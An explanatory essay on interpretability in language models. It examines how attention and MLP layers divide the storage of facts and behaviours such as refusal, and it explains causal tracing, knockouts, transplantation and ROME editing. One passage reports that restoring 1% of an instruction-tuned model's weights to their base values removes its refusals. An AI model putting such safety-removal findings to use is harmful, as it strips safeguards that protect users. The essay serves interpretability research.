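# How examining only MLP layers shapes conclusions about where language models keep knowledge and values

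## What do attention layers and MLP layers do in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. The MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, which many papers call a "feed-forward network", transforms the information at each position separately. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in both layers. Whatever the model has learned is somewhere in its weights, including facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in and tendencies such as refusing requests for help with a bomb.

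Researchers who try to find, change or explain a fact or tendency in a language model have often studied only its MLP layers. They have decent reasons for this, and some recent evidence supports the choice. But a method that never measures attention can't show how much attention contributes, even when the method succeeds. Without understanding the arithmetic of a single block, it is hard to judge how far this choice has shaped conclusions about facts, refusal, persona traits and values.

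### One block, two additions

The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 1,600; in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, it is 4,096. Each block then adds to that vector twice:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the state that enters the block, with one vector of d numbers for each token. Attn(x) is the output of the attention layer and has the same shape, and x′ is the state after the first addition. MLP(x′) is the output of the MLP layer, and x″ is the input to the next block. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The equations omit a normalization step that rescales the vector before each layer, as does *Locate,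 Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers, so researchers can split a prediction into contributions from each.

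However, that sum doesn't show how the MLP layer's contribution depends on the attention layer's. The MLP layer works on x′, which already includes what the attention layer has just added. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the MLP layers at the last position receive only the vector for "in". They can contribute to "Paris" only if some attention layer has brought information over from the earlier tokens. A large contribution from an MLP layer may therefore be a response to information that attention supplied earlier.

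### Attention: where to read, what to move

An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, 25 of them in each layer of GPT-2 XL and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each head uses four weight matrices. Suppose the head is updating position t. It multiplies the vector there by the first matrix to get a query, W_Q xₜ. For position t and every earlier position s it computes a key, W_K xₛ, and a value, W_V xₛ. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each position, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights aₜₛ that sum to one. Later positions get a weight of zero, because the model may not use text that has yet to come. The fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, converts the result back to d numbers:

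headₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ W_O W_V xₛ

The layer's output, Attn(x), is the sum over its heads.

In this formula, the query and key matrices determine the weights aₜₛ, which set the positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the stream after reading from a position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

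Attention layers move information between tokens, but their weights can also hold something fact-like. The matrix product W_O W_V is made of learned weights and can turn what it reads into something different. Elhage and colleagues trained small models without MLP layers and read associations directly off the weights. In a one-layer model, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", "nes" becomes more likely, as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. Because the model had no MLP layers, this association had to be in the attention matrices and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. A model this small can't show where a large one keeps its facts.

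### The MLP layer as a set of keys and values

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to d numbers. Each entry in the longer list belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. Written out neuron by neuron, the layer is a weighted sum:

MLP(x′) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x′)

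The vector kᵢ is neuron i's row of the first matrix. Its dot product with x′ measures how well the input matches a certain direction, and the nonlinear function σ turns the match into the activation mᵢ. The vector vᵢ is the neuron's value vector, which comes from the second matrix and is the same for every input. The neuron adds vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to mᵢ. (Bias terms, where a model has them, add a constant.)

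According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already noticed that one could read this as a memory, with kᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the stored item. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the memory contained. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students searched those texts for recurring patterns and found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

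The results for value vectors were less consistent. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output embedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token. For one neuron in layer 15, that token is "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that activate the neuron most do continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". But even in the upper layers, a neuron's highest-scoring token matched the actual continuation of its top text in at most about 3.5% of cases, though this is far above chance (0.0004%). In the first ten layers the match was close to zero. Single neurons also didn't usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's highest-scoring token differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

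So the key-value formula is exact algebra, but the claim that each neuron stores a legible item is empirical and has partial support. The items Geva and colleagues catalogued were also textual patterns and likely next words, which are not the same as facts about the world. Zhang and colleagues give superposition as another reason for caution. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading the features over overlapping directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

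Many newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, use a gated MLP, which multiplies two dot products to get each neuron's activation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) show in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x′) × (wᵢ · x′), where wᵢ is the neuron's row in a third matrix. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its value vector instead of adding it, and they find that about half the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have a negative activation on average.

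The words "key" and "value" have two meanings, which causes confusion. In an attention head, keys and values are vectors that the head computes from each prompt. In an MLP layer, they are weights, which are the same for every prompt. This makes an MLP neuron convenient to study, since a researcher can inspect its single vector without running the model. An attention head has no such vector, because what it adds depends on the prompt.

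### How the weights divide

MLP layers hold most of the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state has d = 1,600 dimensions. With all heads combined, each of the four attention matrices in a layer has d × d entries, which makes 4d², or 10.2 million weights. The MLP layer has 4d neurons, a ratio that *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) lists for its GPT-2 models, so its two matrices have 4d² entries each, which makes 8d², or 20.5 million weights. The MLP therefore has two thirds of the combined total.

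Llama-3.1-8B differs from this pattern in two ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. Each key-value head serves four query heads, so W_K and W_V are a quarter of the size they would otherwise be, and attention has 2 × (4,096 × 4,096) + 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) ≈ 41.9 million weights per layer. The gated MLP has 14,336 neurons and uses three matrices instead of two, which gives it 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) ≈ 176.2 million weights per layer.

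| Model | Attention weights per layer | MLP weights per layer | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.2 million | 20.5 million | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 million | 3,186 million | 99% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports 114.71 billion MLP weights and 0.96 billion attention weights over 36 layers. In this "mixture of experts" model, each MLP layer contains 128 parallel MLPs, and a small router selects four of them for each token. The 99% is therefore a little misleading. The selected MLPs have about 3.6 billion weights across all layers, so MLPs make up roughly 79% of the layer weights used for each token, close to the figure for Llama.

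These proportions matter as a baseline. If a study of Llama-3.1-8B reports that 80% of the weights relevant to some behaviour are in MLP layers, that is about the share we would expect if the relevant weights were spread evenly across the attention and MLP layers. The attention layers hold a minority of the model's weights, but that is still about 1.3 billion, close to the 1.5 billion in the whole of GPT-2 XL.

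### Tools for testing a layer

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the technique to non-experts, uses one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the weights of the module that produced the activation implement the ability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "causal tracing" as another name for the technique, but the term also has a narrower meaning, a version that first corrupts the prompt's subject with noise.

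In a knockout, researchers set the output of a head, neuron or whole layer to zero and record what the model can no longer do. Zero may be a value the module never normally produces, so they sometimes substitute its average output or its output on another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes all three as ways to corrupt an activation.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the information is present in linearly readable form, but not necessarily that the model uses it. The probe's location also matters, because a layer can add information that was already in the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between probing what a layer adds and comparing the residual stream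 before and after the addition.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a probe for toxic language and subtracted its direction from the final residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.50 to 0.34, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to train a model further with fewer computing resources. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, called an adapter, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The engineer chooses which of the model's matrices get an adapter.

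### Four forms of the MLP-only restriction

- Searching: a researcher looks for the units behind a fact or trait among MLP neurons only.
- Editing: a method changes a fact by rewriting MLP matrices only, as rank-one editing does.
- Training: an engineer places LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices only and leaves the attention weights as they were.
- Explaining: an attribution method breaks down only the MLP part of the computation, or traces behaviour back to training data through MLP weights alone.

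## What can it mean to say that knowledge or a value is located in a layer?

Each of these restrictions can lead to the same kind of conclusion, that a model keeps some fact or tendency in its MLP layers. Studies that seem to disagree about such a conclusion have often tested different claims. If someone reports that refusal is located in the MLP layer of a model's tenth block, they could mean any of the following:

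- Refusal is decodable there: a linear probe can tell from the layer's output whether the model is about to refuse.
- The layer is necessary: when researchers knock it out, the model stops refusing.
- Its weights are enough to transfer the behaviour: researchers copy them from a model that refuses into a model of the same architecture that doesn't, and the second model starts refusing. This test is known as weight transplantation.
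- Changing the layer changes the behaviour: after an edit to its weights, or steering of its output, the model refuses more or less often.
- Training changed it: its weights differ before and after the training that taught the model to refuse.

Decoding and weight comparison are observations, while the other three tests are interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer computes it. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses, they have shown that the intervention works on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

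### How the five claims come apart

Suppose ten attention heads all copy the word "bomb" to the last position of a prompt. A probe can decode the word from the output of each head, but removing any one head has no effect because the other nine supply the same information. Suppose also that another head adds the same vector on every prompt, and that later layers depend on it. Removing this head could ruin the model's answers, even though its output carries no information about the prompt that a probe could decode.

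A component can also be necessary for a behavior without transferring that behavior when copied into another model. If safety training leaves an attention head unchanged, the head has the same weights in the base and tuned models, so copying them from one to the other changes nothing. The tuned model may still be unable to refuse without that head, for example because the head carries information about the harmful word to the position where later layers respond to it.

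Attention heads can pass several tests but fail a stricter one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads that carry a computation such as adding two clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, knocking out five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Simple classifiers could identify the type of task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage.

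Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation, from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, raised it by 1.338. The head seems to have carried something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the tests for necessity, decoding and repair, but all eight failed this transfer test. Quirke leaves open whether any head carries a portable operation, because the method's positive controls worked only in simpler settings.

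Editing can also succeed where decoding fails. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) picked 24 attention heads at random in a 7-billion-parameter model and optimized a separate edit at each one to make the model's answers more truthful. At five of the heads, the edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. Successful edits to facts in MLP layers may also be weak evidence of where those facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the success of such edits was essentially unrelated to the results of causal tracing.

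Training can change weights without much effect on behaviour. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, but let only a subset of each adapter's parameters change. When the subset was random, the weights moved about as far as with a carefully selected subset, yet the model's predictions on maths problems hardly changed.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They found that how much a layer's attention patterns and activations changed was only weakly related to how much its components mattered for the task. But a layer's activations can change simply because the weights of an earlier layer did.

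### A toy model with two modules

The tests can disagree even about a model that we understand completely. Let the strength of some behaviour be

output = a × g

where a is how strongly attention delivers a signal and g is how strongly the MLP responds to it. The product is a crude stand-in for an MLP layer that works on what attention has just added. In the base model a = 0.2 and g = 1, so the output is 0.2. In the tuned model a = 1 and g = 3, so the output is 3. Transplantation allows two hybrids as well:

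| | Base MLP (g = 1) | Tuned MLP (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Base attention (a = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tuned attention (a = 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Transplanting attention alone raises the output by 0.8, and transplanting the MLP alone raises it by 0.4. These gains sum to 1.2, but transplanting both raises the output by 2.8. The remaining 1.6 is the interaction term, which is the change in a multiplied by the change in g. Writing the base values as a₀ and g₀ and the changes as Δa and Δg, the full gain is:

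Δa × g₀ + a₀ × Δg + Δa × Δg = 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.8

More than half of the gain therefore belongs to neither module alone. It appears only when the stronger signal meets the stronger response.

Running the experiment in the other direction gives different shares. Restoring the base attention in the tuned model lowers the output from 3 to 0.6, a loss of 2.4. Restoring the base MLP instead lowers it to 1.0, a loss of 2.0. Attention accounts for 29% of the difference between the models when added to the base model, and 86% when removed from the tuned one. For the MLP, the figures are 14% and 71%, and all four are correct. The Shapley value from game theory splits the interaction term equally, which gives attention 1.6 and the MLP 1.2, but this is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

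The other tests don't settle the matter either:

- Knockout: setting either a or g to zero gives an output of zero, so each module looks wholly responsible.
- Probing: if the signal is present on some prompts and absent on others, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly at the output of either module (assuming no noise). It can do so in the base model too, where the behaviour is weak.
- Comparing weights: g rose by 2 and a by only 0.8, so the MLP changed more. But a grew fivefold and g threefold, so in relative terms attention changed more.
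- Editing: someone who may change only the MLP of the base model can set g to 15 and get the full output of 3. Someone who may change only attention can set a to 3 and get the same result. Neither edit resembles what training did.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure the output. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum, the interaction term vanishes, and attention accounts for 59% of the gain. Many safety tests record only whether the model refused. If this model refused whenever its output exceeded 0.8, transplanting attention would produce a refusal and transplanting the MLP would not, so attention would seem solely responsible. With a threshold of 2, neither transplant alone would produce a refusal.

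The parts of real models depend on one another, though the models are not simple products. Weng and colleagues report evidence that refusal relies on a pathway from attention to MLP layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) found that transplanting additional MLP blocks from a safety-tuned model sometimes reduced refusals.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", but early in training the Pythia models (open models with checkpoints saved throughout training) prefer "John". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) took a single attention head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model and copied its weights into an early checkpoint. Across three model sizes, this recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. The remainder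 could come from other components or from their interaction with this head, and a single transplant isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

The four outputs in the table are enough to calculate the interaction between two modules. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ interventions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, so even if we count each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 quintillion. Researchers have to decide in advance which combinations to try.

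### Why a search over MLP neurons returns MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues use the word "basis" for the set of components that a method ranks. If the basis contains only MLP neurons, the top of the ranking will contain only MLP neurons for any model. In the toy model, a search that varies only g will find that restoring the base MLP removes 71% of the tuned model's gain, and that knocking out the MLP removes the whole output. Both findings are true, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that attention matters less than the MLP, because the search never varied a.

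More careful tests within the same basis won't reveal this error. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for small groups of MLP neurons behind particular predictions. To test whether a group is necessary, the researchers set its neurons to zero and include a baseline with six random neurons. To test whether it is sufficient, they set every MLP neuron in the selected layers to zero except the group and some "always on" neurons. They also check that the prediction changes when the group is set to zero as well, since otherwise almost any group would count as sufficient.

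A group that passes these tests stands out from other MLP neurons. But the attention layers keep running during the tests, so the group is sufficient only in combination with everything that attention supplies. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses the word differently, calling a component sufficient if swapping its activations between two nearly identical sentences shifts the model's predictions about the verb.

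Joshi and colleagues illustrate this kind of limit well with iron filings. A magnetized filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and you can tell them apart only with a magnet.

The most direct control is to repeat the search with attention heads included. In their benchmark tests, Arora and colleagues rank MLP neurons both alone and together with attention heads. The combined ranking still needs a baseline, because 99.8% of the neurons and heads in Llama-3.1-8B are neurons. But a single head has at least 85 times as many weights as a neuron, so a fair comparison has to match the number of weights or the size of the intervention, as well as account for the number of components. Such corrections can move the result in either direction. When Li and colleagues adjusted for how many components of each type their models had, the share of MLP components among the important ones went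 up.

A second control is the two-by-two comparison from the toy model, which changes attention alone, the MLP alone, both, or neither. It measures how much of the effect comes from interaction between the two, which ranking more components individually cannot do.

Random locations are also a useful control, but only if the intervention is equally well suited to each location. Wang and Veitch first used a standard steering method, and steering 16 heads chosen by probes clearly worked better than steering 16 random ones. When they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. The chosen heads had looked special in the first comparison because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes.

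### Is "located" the wrong word?

One could object that it makes no sense to look for the location of a computation that is spread across many components. The interaction term in the toy model doesn't belong to any single component, and assigning it to one would be a mistake. The objection is stronger if components don't have fixed roles, because then a location found on one task may not hold for another.

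There is good evidence that roles vary with the task, at least for attention heads. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026, *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*) gave models three facts about which points in a small network are connected, and asked about one of them. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they added a vector to early activations that made the models answer about the second fact, although the written question was still about the first. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two facts had opposite answers.

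The weights stayed the same, but the heads now responded to different information. For one later head, the share of its response that depended on the second fact rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. But restoring this head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so the choice between the two facts wasn't located there in any strong sense.

Another of Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments resembles the toy model. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen on similar tasks, applied the same push to an earlier attention head, and measured the response of a later one. The mean squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma, and 1.5 times as large in Qwen, when the fact in question could affect the answer as when it couldn't. How strongly one component responds to another therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, so a real model has no single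 value of g. These experiments used simple artificial tasks and intervened on attention heads and the residual stream, so they don't show whether MLP neurons change roles as much.

A layer's role can also reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the residual stream at the second "John" with random values in several middle layers of a small Pythia model. This raised the average score for the correct answer, "Mary", over "John" from −0.75 to +0.17 in an early checkpoint, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34 in the fully trained model.

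The best reply to the objection is that a location can be useful even if the behaviour also depends on other parts of the model. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base version and learned which rows of the weight matrices, in both attention and MLP layers, to restore to their base values to remove refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights raised the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how helpfully it answers harmful requests, from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Choosing 1% of the weights with a different ranking method raised the StrongREJECT score to only 59.5 and did much more harm to the model's ability to follow instructions. The choice of weights clearly matters, even if many components jointly produce refusal. Mohapatra and Bassett similarly suggest that measuring how influence changes with the task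 could help researchers alter one behaviour while preserving others, though they haven't tested this.

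## Why did so many methods come to examine only MLP layers?

Until about 2020, most research on the inner workings of transformers dealt with attention. Geva and colleagues turned to MLP layers because few people had asked what they do, although they hold most of the weights. Over the next four years, other researchers used their view of MLP layers as memories to build methods for finding and rewriting facts in a model. Some of them did compare MLP layers with attention layers, but researchers later drew a broader conclusion than those comparisons supported.

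### Knowledge neurons

The idea of a memory didn't originally favour MLP layers over attention. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, a 2019 proposal merged the two kinds of layer by giving attention layers an extra set of keys and values that are the same for every prompt.

One of Geva and colleagues' experiments also suggests how much MLP neurons depend on attention. They took the 50 texts that most activated each of 1,600 neurons and deleted the first token, the last token or a random one. Deleting the last token generally changed the neurons' activation most, but it had less effect in the upper layers. The neurons there were probably also responding to earlier words, which only attention layers could have brought to their position.

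In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than text patterns. They gave BERT-base, a 12-block model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They hypothesized that MLP layers store the facts, and they scored each of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons at the position of the blank but did not score any attention heads.

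To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps. At each step they measured how sensitive P, the probability of the right answer, was to the activation:

score = (w / 20) × Σₖ P′(k × w / 20), for k = 1 to 20

Here P′ is the derivative of P with respect to the neuron's activation. The sum approximates the total change in P as the activation goes from zero to its normal level, so the score estimates how much knocking out that neuron alone would change P.

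Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They tuned the cut-off for each type of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five. That tuning is part of the reason storage looks so compact in their results, at an average of 4.13 neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons picked only for high activation had almost no effect. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the value vectors of about four neurons per fact, the model gave the new answer they wanted in 34% of cases, but it never did when they rewrote random neurons. The selected neurons clearly affect the answer, but zeroing them leaves most of its probability intact, and the control groups also consisted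 of MLP neurons.

### Causal tracing

Attention did get a hearing in the next paper. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record all its activations. The right answer is "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings, and the model usually loses the answer.
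3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten samples of noise for each. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. They had expected a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding.

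They then asked whether MLP or attention layers were responsible. The output of any single layer made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The table shows the average probability of the right answer, using the best-placed group of layers in each case:

| What they restored | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (corrupted run) | 8.5% |
| Attention layers at the last subject token | 10.1% |
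| MLP layers at the last subject token | 15.0% |
| Attention layers at the last token of the prompt | 16.5% |
| Everything (clean run) | 27.0% |

At the last subject token, MLP layers had about four times the effect of attention layers, but the largest effect in the table was from attention layers at the end of the prompt. If one instead picks the best location separately for each fact, MLP layers have the larger effect, at 23.6% compared with 19.4% for attention. The best location varies between facts, and for "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Based on these figures, the two kinds of layer are about equally important to recall, but in different places.

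To explain this pattern, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the model recognize the subject and recall its properties, and that attention layers higher up copy the result to the end of the prompt. This fits the data, but causal tracing can't confirm that the attention layers only copy. Restoring their outputs brings back the answer whether they move a finished "Seattle" or help extract it from a more general description of the Space Needle.

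### The severing test

Meng and colleagues had one more argument for the MLP layers. They again restored the clean residual stream at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The later MLP layers could no longer respond to the restored state, so any remaining effect had to come by another route, such as attention layers at later positions reading that state.

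With the MLP layers frozen, restoring the state at a low layer no longer helped, but restoring it at a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The state at low layers therefore lacks something the model needs for the answer, and the MLP layers in between add it. When Meng and colleagues froze the attention layers at the same token instead, they did not see this difference between low and high layers.

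This is good evidence that MLP layers do necessary work at the last subject token, but weaker evidence about attention. The researchers froze attention only at the subject, so the attention layers at the end of the prompt, which had the largest average effect, kept running. The restored state also already contained whatever earlier attention layers had gathered, such as the information that "Needle" follows "Space", so freezing the later attention layers couldn't reveal what the earlier ones had contributed.

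Meng and colleagues were more cautious about larger models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, attention had a more visible effect in the first few layers at the last subject token. They wrote that attention weights might play a larger role in storing facts in these models, but also suggested that models with fewer layers may have to process the subject's name more quickly. Later researchers have repeated causal tracing on other model families and found a larger role for attention.

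### How to write a fact into a matrix

Causal tracing concerns activations, but Meng and colleagues wanted to know about weights. If middle MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to insert a new fact by changing a single matrix in one of them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. ROME treats the layer's whole list of activations as a "key" and its whole output vector as a "value", whereas Geva and colleagues assigned one key and one value to each neuron.

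To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key k\* that represents the subject and a value v\* that produces the new answer. It computes k\* by averaging the activations at the last subject token over 20 texts, each with different random words before the name. It then uses gradient descent to find v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".

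What remains is to find a matrix W′ that maps k\* to v\* and disturbs other facts as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. The method assumes that W is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix should minimize the same squared error, ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k\* = v\*. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for this constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

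W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Now subtract the first equation from the second, and write C for K Kᵀ:

(W′ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k\* and use the constraint. This gives v\* = Wk\* + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, and therefore

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one. The column, v\* − Wk\*, is the difference between the output we want and the output we have. The row determines which inputs the change affects.

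In two dimensions, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Then Wk\* = (1, 0), so the difference v\* − Wk\* is (−1, 1). The row vector is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The update therefore has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But the output changes for an input that overlaps with the edited key. For example, (1, 1) used to give (1, 1) and now gives (0, 2).

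The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, limits this kind of damage for common inputs. Suppose the two coordinates tend to be active together, so that C has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The row vector divided by the denominator then becomes (1, −0.5). The edited key still gives (0, 1), but the input (1, 1) now gives (0.5, 1.5), which is closer to its old output. However, the edit now also changes the output for the rarer input (0, 1).

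This derivation needs only a matrix, an input key and an output value, so it gives no reason to prefer MLP matrices over others. Meng and colleagues note that any linear operation can serve as such a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention layers or separate MLP layers. The derivation also applies to an attention layer's output matrix, W_O, whose key is the combined information that the heads have read and whose value is the layer's contribution to the residual stream. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula to edit W_O and the MLP matrix together.

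### ROME's results and its comparison with attention

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test whether edited models behave as intended, and ROME did well on it. After single edits to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After edits based on Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, the model preferred the new answer in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing.

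ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the MLP effect. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as support for their account of how facts are stored, but researchers dispute whether a successful edit can show where a fact was stored.

In an appendix, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares ROME, which edits an MLP layer, with an edit to attention. The attention edit fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33, near the peak of the late attention effect, and limited how far each weight could move. Both methods could make GPT-2 XL complete the original prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But when the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the output described the tower as a symbol of France after the attention edit and as the symbol of Rome after the ROME edit. The prompt "The Eiffel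 Tower is right across from" was completed with "the Eiffel Tower" after the attention edit and with St. Peter's Basilica after the ROME edit.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the attention edit had taught the model to repeat a phrase rather than a fact. That may be right, but the two edits differed in more than the type of layer they changed. ROME applied a calculated rank-one update to a middle layer, while the attention edit used fine-tuning on a late one. The attention edit also left out the output matrix W_O, the natural counterpart of the matrix that ROME edits.

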